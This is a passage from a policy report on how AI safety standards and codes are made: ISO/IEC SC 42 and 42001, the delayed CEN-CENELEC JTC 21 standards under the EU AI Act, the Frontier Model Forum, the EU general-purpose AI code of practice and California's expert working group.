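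The editor and the convenor hold the day-to-day influence, because the editor keeps the draft and the convenor decides when a working group agrees. *Bias baked in* (2025), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia convened some of its working groups. None of them can pass a standard alone, but they can shape the text that countries vote on.

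SC 42 has begun work closer to frontier safety. ETUC lists projects on red teaming (attacking a model to find its failures), the risks of generative AI and the reporting of AI incidents. The first two will be technical specifications, which need only a two-thirds vote in the committee and are reviewed after three years. These seem to suit a fast-changing subject better than full standards, though three years is still a long time for a red-teaming method to go without review.

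### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of a frontier developer

ISO and IEC circulated an enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 42001 in 2022 and published the standard in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages its AI work, and requires the organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. The organisation must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, design records and information for users. An organisation may leave out a control if it explains why in writing. An outside certifier can check how the organisation manages its AI work against the standard and issue a certificate.

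ISO/IEC 42001 mainly supplies the record, one of the four components in the cyber example at the start of the report. Suppose one developer restricts access to any model that completes three of ten simulated intrusions, while another does so only when a model completes eight. Both can hold the certificate if each wrote down its rule, followed it and reviewed it. The standard does not specify which intrusions to simulate, and it never requires a developer to delay a release.

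The organisation also decides which of its activities the certificate covers, so anyone relying on a certificate should check its scope. A developer could, for example, certify the service it sells and leave out its research on unreleased models.

Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic and the technology services company Infosys among the standard's users. A certificate shows customers that someone is responsible for AI risk and keeps records, which is useful when buying a product, but it provides very little information about whether a particular model is dangerous.

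### The European request and the missed deadline

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of European standards bodies, created JTC 21 in June 2021. In May 2023, before the AI Act was law, the European Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cyber security. The deadline was 30 April 2025. Under the Act as passed, the main duties for high-risk AI would apply from August 2026, so the Commission and companies would have had 15 months to review the standards and prepare.

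The European Commission and JTC 21 split control of the agenda. The Commission chooses the subjects, JTC 21 writes the text, and the Commission decides whether to cite the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only a cited standard gives the presumption of conformity. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said that seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as observers without a vote. They could explain the law and warn of problems, but the Commission has no power over the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements.

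A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 took up much of JTC 21's time. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, large US technology companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt it as the Act's quality management standard. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said the standard covered an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act covered products. The meaning of "risk" also differed, from risk to the organisation in ISO/IEC 42001 to risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights in the Act. One expert said the ISO definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit.

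The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this purpose. JTC 21 agreed to review it line by line and keep what fitted the Act, but the dispute had delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Some people who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory suspected companies of causing delays on purpose. That is hard to establish, because companies that had built their procedures around ISO/IEC 42001 had an honest reason to defend it.

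Slides in a Council of the EU working paper list three other causes: the technical difficulty of the subject, the time needed for consensus and the many experts who were new to drafting standards. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, the scope of the standards and how the standards fitted together.

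### The October 2025 shortcuts

CEN and CENELEC's technical boards, which supervise their committees, intervened in autumn 2025. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. Two weeks later they adopted two further measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called exceptional and temporary:

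- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments".
- A draft that passed its public enquiry could go straight to publication without the usual formal vote.

The aim was to have the standards available by the end of 2026. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people involved opposed the decision. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, said several committee members had warned that it could undermine consensus. The chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of the experts' concerns, according to ETUC.

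The small drafting group is probably the less serious change. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work there and at most five wrote the standards. Naming the drafters might even make them easier to hold to account, but CEN and CENELEC's confidentiality rules currently prevent this.

Skipping the formal vote has a more serious drawback. Normally, a committee uses the comments from the public enquiry to revise the text before members vote on it. Under the shortcut, JTC 21 would deal with those comments in the next version of the standard. If a consumer group found a serious gap during the enquiry, the first version could still go to the Commission with the gap in it. The Commission could refuse to cite that version, but the public would have lost its only formal opportunity to change the text before the Commission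 received it.

### What was ready by late 2026

JTC 21's first finished standard for the Act was EN 18286, on quality management. It sets out how providers of high-risk AI should organise governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. The Commission's decision to cite it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

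| Standard | Public enquiry began | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | October 2025 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Cyber security (prEN 18282) | 7 May 2026 | Publication listed for January 2027 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | May 2026 | Draft |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | 28 May 2026 | Publication listed for May 2027 |

The enquiry stage for the logging draft was due in February 2025, according to its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, which makes the draft more than 15 months late. The cyber security draft was about eight months late by the dates in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. Work on data quality and bias was further behind, and JTC 21 was still expecting its first working drafts on them in November 2025, two and a half years after the request.

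EN 18286 also shows how long the procedure takes when there is no dispute. The working group agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the Commission cited it exactly a year later. The standard apparently did not take the main shortcut, which is to skip the formal vote, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026.

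### How the delay moved the law

Parliament and the Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, less than a month before the main ones were due to apply. Duties for uses such as hiring and law enforcement moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made the change, gives late standards as a reason. It says that national authorities and arrangements for checking conformity were also late, and that these delays together made compliance more burdensome than expected.

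A private committee's missed deadline thus helped change the date a public law took effect. The change was still avoidable, because the duties are in the Act itself and a company can comply without following any standard. The Act also allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if suitable standards are missing, which is close to the fallback that shortens delay in Farrell and Simcoe's model. But in February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning common specifications and might issue guidance instead, so the prospect of them gave participants little reason to hurry.

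The Commission's first proposal for the postponement, in November 2025, would have started the duties only after the Commission had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final law's fixed dates are better because, under the first proposal, a company that disliked the duties could have delayed them further by slowing down the committee.

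The new dates still leave companies little time. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it. If the logging standard appears at the end of May 2027 and the Commission takes as long to cite it, companies will have about three months to apply it before the December deadline.

### High-risk uses and frontier models

None of these standards is for frontier AI safety. The Act's high-risk category depends mainly on what a system is for, so a simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk, but the ability to break into well-defended networks doesn't make a model high-risk. The Act regulates the most capable models separately, through duties on general-purpose AI that are detailed in a code of practice. A frontier developer would need JTC 21's standards only for a high-risk system of its own, such as a recruitment tool built on its model.

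Some of the content could carry over to frontier AI standards. Frontier developers also need to keep logs, control changes to a system and record who approved a release. A cyber security standard for protecting a hospital's AI system from tampering would cover some of the measures needed to protect a frontier model from theft. But JTC 21 has no reason to specify how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

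The European Commission's checklist for reviewing standards may be more useful to a body writing frontier AI standards than the standards it is used to review. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should apply to the product, not to the competence or resources of its maker. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels would fail the criterion on arbitrary choices because they rest on judgement.

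JTC 21 itself has found this hard. Hallensleben told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to specify processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, gave the example of bias in data. A company could follow every prescribed step for finding and correcting bias, and its system could still discriminate.

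### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's experts. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who said they took part, or whom others described as taking part. It found 143:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
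| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies made up 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies and nearly a quarter from American ones. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees. The study lists neither OpenAI nor Anthropic among the participants, which fits Roberts and Ziosi's finding that frontier developers were largely absent from traditional standards bodies.

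The Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200 in January 2025, and CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025) reported more than 300 for a plenary that May. If the committee had exactly 200 members, the Observatory missed 57 of them. The corporate and consultancy share would then be 39% if none of the 57 belonged to those groups and 68% if all did.

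The closest thing to an official count gives the opposite result. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent its members a questionnaire in March 2025, and the European Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The counts may differ partly because they categorise people differently, since a self-employed consultant could count as "independent" in one survey and as a consultancy in the other. People who answer a questionnaire on diversity may also be unrepresentative of the committee. Outsiders cannot tell which count is more accurate, because the results are on an internal platform and the Commission's summary gives no response rate.

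CEN and CENELEC have defended the process without giving figures of their own. In October 2025 they said JTC 21 had brought together the widest range of participants ever involved in European AI standards. In an annex to the Commission's reply, they pointed to the committee's website, its LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else took part or whom they work for, and the internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

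Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, about this secrecy. It wanted the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude AI providers and their expertise. That is a fair objection to banning providers, but publishing members' affiliations would exclude nobody. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho welcomed the Commission's answers but said that public access to minutes and membership remained unresolved.

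### Why open membership still favours those who can pay

Anyone with an interest can apply to join a national standards body, and many do. Large companies have an advantage because they can more easily afford to take part.

A company with offices in ten European countries can join ten national bodies and put its case in each before the countries meet, while a consumer group with one office can join only one. One expert described hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, and later realising that they all had the same line manager. Companies can also pay consultants to join where they have no office, and the consultants do not have to say publicly who their client is. Votes are still cast by country, and each delegation must follow the position its national committee agreed, but the company can help shape several of those positions.

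Taking part also takes a lot of time, and experts usually pay for their own travel. A representative of the trade union confederation told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering feedback and attending meetings was a full-time job. One person from a non-profit organisation waited nine months to get access to the documents. Anyone who also wants to influence the ISO texts that JTC 21 may borrow has to follow SC 42, which roughly doubles the work.

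Companies that already have an internal policy can offer it as a first draft. According to the study, a Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 and then JTC 21's work on the same subject. In the formal models' terms, that employee could choose the starting text both times, but not the final text.

European law tries to correct the imbalance by funding four organisations that can attend meetings and comment but cannot vote. The European Commission puts their average annual grants at €1.65 million for the one representing small businesses, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for environmental interests and €366,000 for workers. The total of about €4.2 million covers all their work on European standards, from toys to machinery, so only part of it goes to AI.

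The money has made some difference. Small Business Standards, one of the four, convenes the working group that produced EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that they contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Large companies also failed to get ISO/IEC 42001 accepted unchanged, despite their numbers, because it did not meet the Act's requirements and the Commission could refuse to cite it. Mueller and Yoo argue that careful design and government support can limit industry capture. JTC 21's record partly supports this, but the most effective limit was the Commission's power to reject a standard.

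A frontier AI body could copy the useful parts of this arrangement fairly cheaply. It could pay for the time of civil society experts, appoint some of them as convenors and publish everyone's employer and clients. It could also count all experts from one company as a single voice when judging consensus, even if they come from different countries.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is a non-profit with its own staff, and its member companies fund it. The Forum has the expertise that SC 42 and JTC 21 lack, because its members build and test frontier models. But it is much less independent of industry than either committee, because only companies that develop frontier models can join. Civil society groups and governments have no vote.

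In October 2023 the Forum also announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside research, financed by its members and several philanthropic donors. The sum is small for such large companies, though about as much as the American government's testing centre received in a year.

The Forum's publications cover questions that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open. In 2024 it issued short papers on good practice in safety evaluations and on what a developer's safety framework should contain. In 2025 it issued longer technical reports on testing for dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. They describe and compare the members' methods but do not set a common pass mark, and the Forum has no procedure for penalising a member that ignores them.

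Roberts and Ziosi found that documents from consortia such as the Forum often work much like formal standards, and that this overlap is one reason few companies adopt the formal ones. A developer that has helped to write a Forum report on cyber testing has little reason to repeat the work at ISO. The Forum published its reports within months, while SC 42 was still drafting its document on red teaming. The Forum was faster partly because its members did not have to agree on one answer.

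There is limited evidence that the Forum changed what its members do. All six had published a framework for managing severe risks by February 2025, but the timing suggests other causes. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023 and Google in May 2024, all before the Forum issued its paper on frameworks. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published theirs in February 2025. They may have used the paper, but they had promised governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks by then. xAI was not one of the six, but it made the same promise and published a draft framework that month, so the promise explains all four February publications better than Forum membership does.

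A March 2025 agreement is better evidence. The member companies promised to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and worrying new capabilities. Competitors do not normally share such information, so the Forum seems to have produced some cooperation that would otherwise have been difficult. Outsiders cannot see how much the companies share or whether a warning has ever changed a release.

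O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe a common route to safety standards in the United States. Informal networks of industry experts first agree on good practice, a private standards organisation then turns some of it into a standard through an open procedure, and a law may later refer to that standard. The Forum can help its members agree on good practice. To write standards through an open procedure as well, it would have to admit members who do not build frontier models, answer their objections and accept that they could outvote its founders. The Standards Authority that three of its members now plan will face the same choice.

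O'Keefe and colleagues also list what a new organisation for advanced AI would need, including free access to its standards, rapid updates and accreditation by ANSI. The Forum already publishes its reports for free and works quickly. Accreditation would be harder because it requires openness and a balance of interests.

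## Temporary panels: the European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Commission asked 13 outside experts, rather than JTC 21, to write detailed rules for the most capable AI models. The experts worked for less than a year and then disbanded. Their General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is probably the closest thing to a shared frontier AI safety standard that a regulator now uses.

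The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every developer of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes such risk in any model whose training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

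### The mandate in Article 56

The AI Act states the duties for these models in a few lines. Developers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. Article 56 required the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, to encourage and facilitate a code that would set out in detail how to meet these duties. The code had to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties took effect.

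A code carries less legal weight than a European standard. According to the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), developers can rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance, but only a suitable harmonised standard would give them the presumption of conformity. They can also use neither and prove compliance in another way.

If the code was late or inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself. In the bargaining models, a fallback like this discourages stalling. Developers had less opportunity to stall here anyway, because nobody voted on the text.

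### Who wrote the drafts

The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024 by inviting applications to take part and asking the public a set of questions. It then made most of the decisions about how the panel would work. It appointed the chairs and vice-chairs, decided who was eligible to participate, divided the work among four groups and set the timetable. It also proposed the first version of the list of systemic risks.

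Candidates for chair had to be academics or other independent experts with no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality, and they had to declare any interests related to the code. The chairs were unpaid. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on developers' internal governance. Of the other two groups, one covered risk assessment and the other covered the rules on transparency and copyright.

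Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They came from AI developers, companies that build on other firms' models, civil society, copyright holders and universities. They could comment on each draft, but only the chairs could change it.

| Date | Text | What the chairs worked from | What developers could do |
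|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | More than 430 answers to the public questions | Meet the chairs on 23 October, then comment until 28 November |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | Comments on the first draft | Comment in writing, attend group meetings and meet the chairs again in January |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Comments on the second draft | Comment until 30 March and meet the chairs in late March |
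| 10 July 2025 | Final text | Comments on the third draft | Decide whether to sign |

Developers met the chairs three weeks before the first draft appeared. This was valuable because later comments could only be responses to an existing text.

Only the chairs could propose text, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model, but they needed others to accept it. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to find the code adequate, and each developer could decline to sign. Developers therefore had a good deal of leverage without a vote. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, quotes a civil society representative who said the code would be "a joke" without the developers' signatures. The representative thought the drafters would concede just enough to get developers to sign.

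The workload also affected who had influence. The European Commission counted more than 1,600 written submissions over the whole process, or about 120 for each of the 13 experts. Consultants hired by the AI Office helped review or summarise them, according to people who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory. An expert with little time may read only the summary, so whoever writes it can decide which objections the expert notices.

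The third draft arrived nearly a month late, and the May deadline passed without a final text. Andrews noted in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that publication came three weeks before the legal duties began. Developers had expected three months to prepare. Even so, the panel finished just over nine months after its opening meeting, whereas JTC 21 needed more than three years from the Commission's request to its first published standard.

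### How the list of systemic risks changed

The list of systemic risks determines what a developer must test for. It changed in every draft, and discrimination was the most disputed item.

| Text | Risks that every developer must assess | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | One list, from cyber attacks to large-scale discrimination | On the list |
| Second draft | A required list, with a weaker second list of "additional risks for consideration" | "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" still required |
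| Third draft | A shorter required list | On the optional list |
| Final text | Four named risks, plus any others that the developer's own review finds to be systemic | One of the subjects the review must consider |

*EU AI Act*, by the compliance software company Enzai, describes the first list of risks. The code's second draft moved most risks affecting fundamental rights, democracy and the environment to the weaker list. The third draft required developers to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, objected that developers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

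The final text names four risks that a developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also work through broader categories, including public health and fundamental rights, and identify any other systemic risk its model poses. If it found that its model could help someone manipulate a national benefits system and wrongly exclude thousands of people, it would have to decide whether this was a systemic risk and record its reasoning.

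### Explanations for the change

Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the removal of discrimination from the required list to lobbying. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for the change in papers they sent to member states, and the change appeared in the next draft. The identical wording suggests coordination, though both companies may have copied a trade association's text. The sequence fits the lobbying explanation but does not prove it.

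There was also a legal argument for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and discrimination does not obviously meet that test because much simpler programs can discriminate too. But the definition was already in force when the chairs included discrimination in their first two drafts, so it can't explain why they changed the list in March. It may still explain why the companies' argument persuaded them.

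Politics may explain the timing better. In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden", and the third draft appeared a month later. The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, but Euronews (2025) and other outlets reported it only in late April. The letter therefore probably did not cause the changes in the third draft, although it may have affected the final text.

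According to the European Commission's summary of the third draft, the chairs gave a more general reason for their drafting, which was the need to balance clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt as technology changes. This explains some of the softer wording elsewhere, such as replacing copyright checks on other firms' datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information, but not why one risk moved from a required list to an optional one.

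The final text restored part of what the third draft had removed. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament had expressed "great concern" to Virkkunen, and civil society groups had also written to her, so objections from people other than developers seem to have mattered too. Most likely, the companies had an arguable legal point and made it when the Commission was keen to reduce burdens. The published drafts do not include enough reasoning to separate the effect of the legal argument from that of the Commission's wish to reduce burdens. A future panel could fix this with little effort by publishing a short explanation for each important change and naming the submissions that asked for it.

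The change did less damage to frontier AI safety than one might expect from the dispute, because assessing the four named risks stayed compulsory. Most dangerous-capability tests address those four risks.

### Whether the code exceeded the law

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. Google and Microsoft also told governments that the code would "go beyond the scope of the AI Act". The European Commission replied that the code neither creates nor extends obligations, because it is a voluntary way to meet duties already in the Act.

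External testing is a good case for judging this dispute. The first draft required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before deploying a model with systemic risk, and named the AI Office and outside evaluators as possible testers. The Decoder pointed out that the Act did not provide for such external audits. The Act requires a developer to evaluate its model, but a developer could argue that its own staff can do that.

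The final *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept the requirement for outside evaluators and added two exemptions. A developer does not need them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the required assessment. It is also exempt if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

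The first exemption is sensible for a small update. The second is riskier because few organisations can test frontier models, and the developer largely controls how attractive the work is to them. An evaluator may decline an offer of two weeks of access with no view of the model's reasoning, and the developer could then report that it found nobody suitable. A public list of qualified evaluators, kept by the AI Office, would make that claim easier to check.

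The code is more specific than the Act, as the companies said, but that is the purpose of a code under Article 56. A developer who rejects external testing can try to show that another method meets the same duty. Whether this is a real choice depends on how readily the AI Office accepts other methods, which nobody could know in 2025.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that large companies could mostly meet the most demanding requirements, though he warned that this did not make the draft sound in every respect. Meta was attacking the same draft, and his judgement weakens the claim that the code threatened innovation at companies of Meta's size.

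The safety chapter also leaves the most contested decision to developers. Each one defines levels of risk in its own safety framework and states which level it will accept. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the code therefore sets no pass mark, but it goes further than that standard on external testing and safeguards.

### The complaint about access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their complaint about the drafting in April 2025. They objected mainly to the workshops where the chairs met developers without other participants. Fifteen of the invited organisations, nearly half, were US companies. About 350 other organisations could attend only the working groups and plenary meetings.

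Those meetings were online and crowded. Participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or use a chat. Nicole Pfister Fetz, Secretary General of the European Writers Council, asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

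Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Developers did make up less than a tenth of the organisations. But numbers matter most when participants vote, and here the chairs decided everything, so time with the chairs mattered more. Developers had more of that time than other participants did.

The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified the separate meetings by saying that the code is mainly addressed to developers. This argument is reasonable, because developers know what a test costs and, in a small meeting, may explain a security weakness that they would never describe to 1,000 people. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society.

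The secrecy is harder to defend. The European Commission (2024) had said it would ensure transparency, for example by giving all participants minutes of the workshops, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said this did not happen. The chairs wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they strove to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible. Publishing the drafts helped, and JTC 21 does much less. But the chairs held their first workshop for civil society only after the third draft, when, according to van der Geest, the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

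The groups also objected to the consultants. Wavestone, which led the consortium, had won a Microsoft partner award while supporting the AI Office, and another member, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying corporate members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in June that the two groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. The AI Office had applied a strict independence test to the chairs, and it should have applied the same test to anyone who summarised comments for them.

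Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote on 30 June that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. By then the formal rounds of comment were over, so the other participants had no regular way to respond.

### Approval and signatures

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the final text on 10 July. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reported that the Commission published an opinion on 1 August, the day before the duties took effect, finding the code adequate. The AI Board reached the same conclusion. The Act allows the Commission to go further and give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, a binding decision that carries out a law, but the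 August opinion did not do this.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that had signed all three chapters by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Meta announced its refusal to sign eight days after the code was published. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, the same objection Meta had made to the second draft. Meta still had to comply with the Act, but it had to show compliance by its own method.

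xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It must prove compliance with the transparency and copyright duties in another way, and the European Commission warns that a developer who opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of the code for that subject. The option was useful all the same. One non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that developers had resisted external evaluation far less than the copyright rules. If the code had been a single document, xAI might have rejected the safety rules because of its objections to the copyright rules. Drafters of a frontier AI standard should keep safety separate from commercial disputes for the same reason.

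The number of signatures overstates how far developers accept the code. The Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they followed the code, which is more predictable for developers than having to defend their own method of compliance. It also said that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Signing in 2025 therefore placed little burden on developers and gave them some protection, so a developer could sign even if it thought the drafting had been unfair.

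### Who interprets the code now

The chairs' work ended with the final text. The AI Office now interprets the code and decides when to update it. The office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027, and it may propose a faster procedure. OpenAI classified its first "High" and "Critical" cyber models within 14 months of the code's publication, before that review was due. The code can accommodate some of this change, but only because it lets developers set their own risk levels and doesn't set a pass mark itself.

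The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where it and the signatories discuss how to apply the commitments and signatories can comment on draft guidance. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reported that most signatories had joined and that the office must convene it at least once a year. The taskforce may consult outsiders, but they are not members. Civil society groups, which had a right to comment on drafts of the code, now depend on an invitation or a public consultation to give their views.

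The taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, shows how much interpretation can matter. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a discussion of specific measures in the safety and copyright chapters. According to Digital-Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office took two positions on safety:

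- Evidence of how people use a model after release can form part of the monitoring that the code requires and feed into the developer's risk assessment. Tests before release are not enough.
- Developers may rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Under such a clause, a developer counts only the risk its model adds to what other available models already pose.

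The second position could make a large difference. If marginal risk clauses were easy to use, then once one company released a model that could break into well-defended networks, every other developer could argue that its own equally dangerous model added almost no risk. Safeguards would fall to the level of the least careful company. The AI Office closed most of this loophole without amending the text. A future office could read the clause more generously, also without amending it, and the chairs would have no say.

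The European Commission has also published detailed advice on single commitments. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Developers must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The report analyses the commitment's wording, purpose and related law, compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries, and adds a checklist. Developers still needed this much guidance on one commitment 15 months after the code was published, which suggests that the panel's short schedule left a lot of drafting unfinished.

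### How regulators have used it since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, require corrective action and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, with Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as lead scientific adviser. The office now has more technical help than it had during the drafting of the code.

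*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes how OpenAI, two days before enforcement began, set out how its practices matched the code. This is evidence that the code shapes how a leading developer presents its work, though a company can match its existing practices to a code without changing them.

The first requests for information followed within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One set asked about security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that some of the most advanced developers received it. The other went to more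 than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

The questions on external evaluation matter because this requirement seemed to go furthest beyond the Act. Mätzler also reports that the AI Office expects a developer either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If that is how the office assesses companies that have not signed, the chapters have become the benchmark for everyone, and Meta's complaint about their scope has more force than in 2025. The requests are only a first step, however, and more important evidence will come from whether the office accepts a well-argued alternative from one of these companies.

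The code has therefore gained influence since its authors left, mainly because it is backed by law and a permanent office has the power to ask questions. The same text would probably have had much less effect if a panel had delivered it to a government without such an office.

### California's working group

California used a temporary panel to advise on policy rather than to write a code. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on frontier AI safety and asked a group of experts what to do instead. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, which published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. The report set out principles for legislators but included no tests, and no commitments for developers to sign.

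Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) that September. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) traces the law's basic approach to the working group's report. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims.

| What the working group recommended | What SB 53 requires |
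|---|---|
| Public information about safety practices | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model |
| A system for reporting incidents | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees who report serious risks have legal protection |
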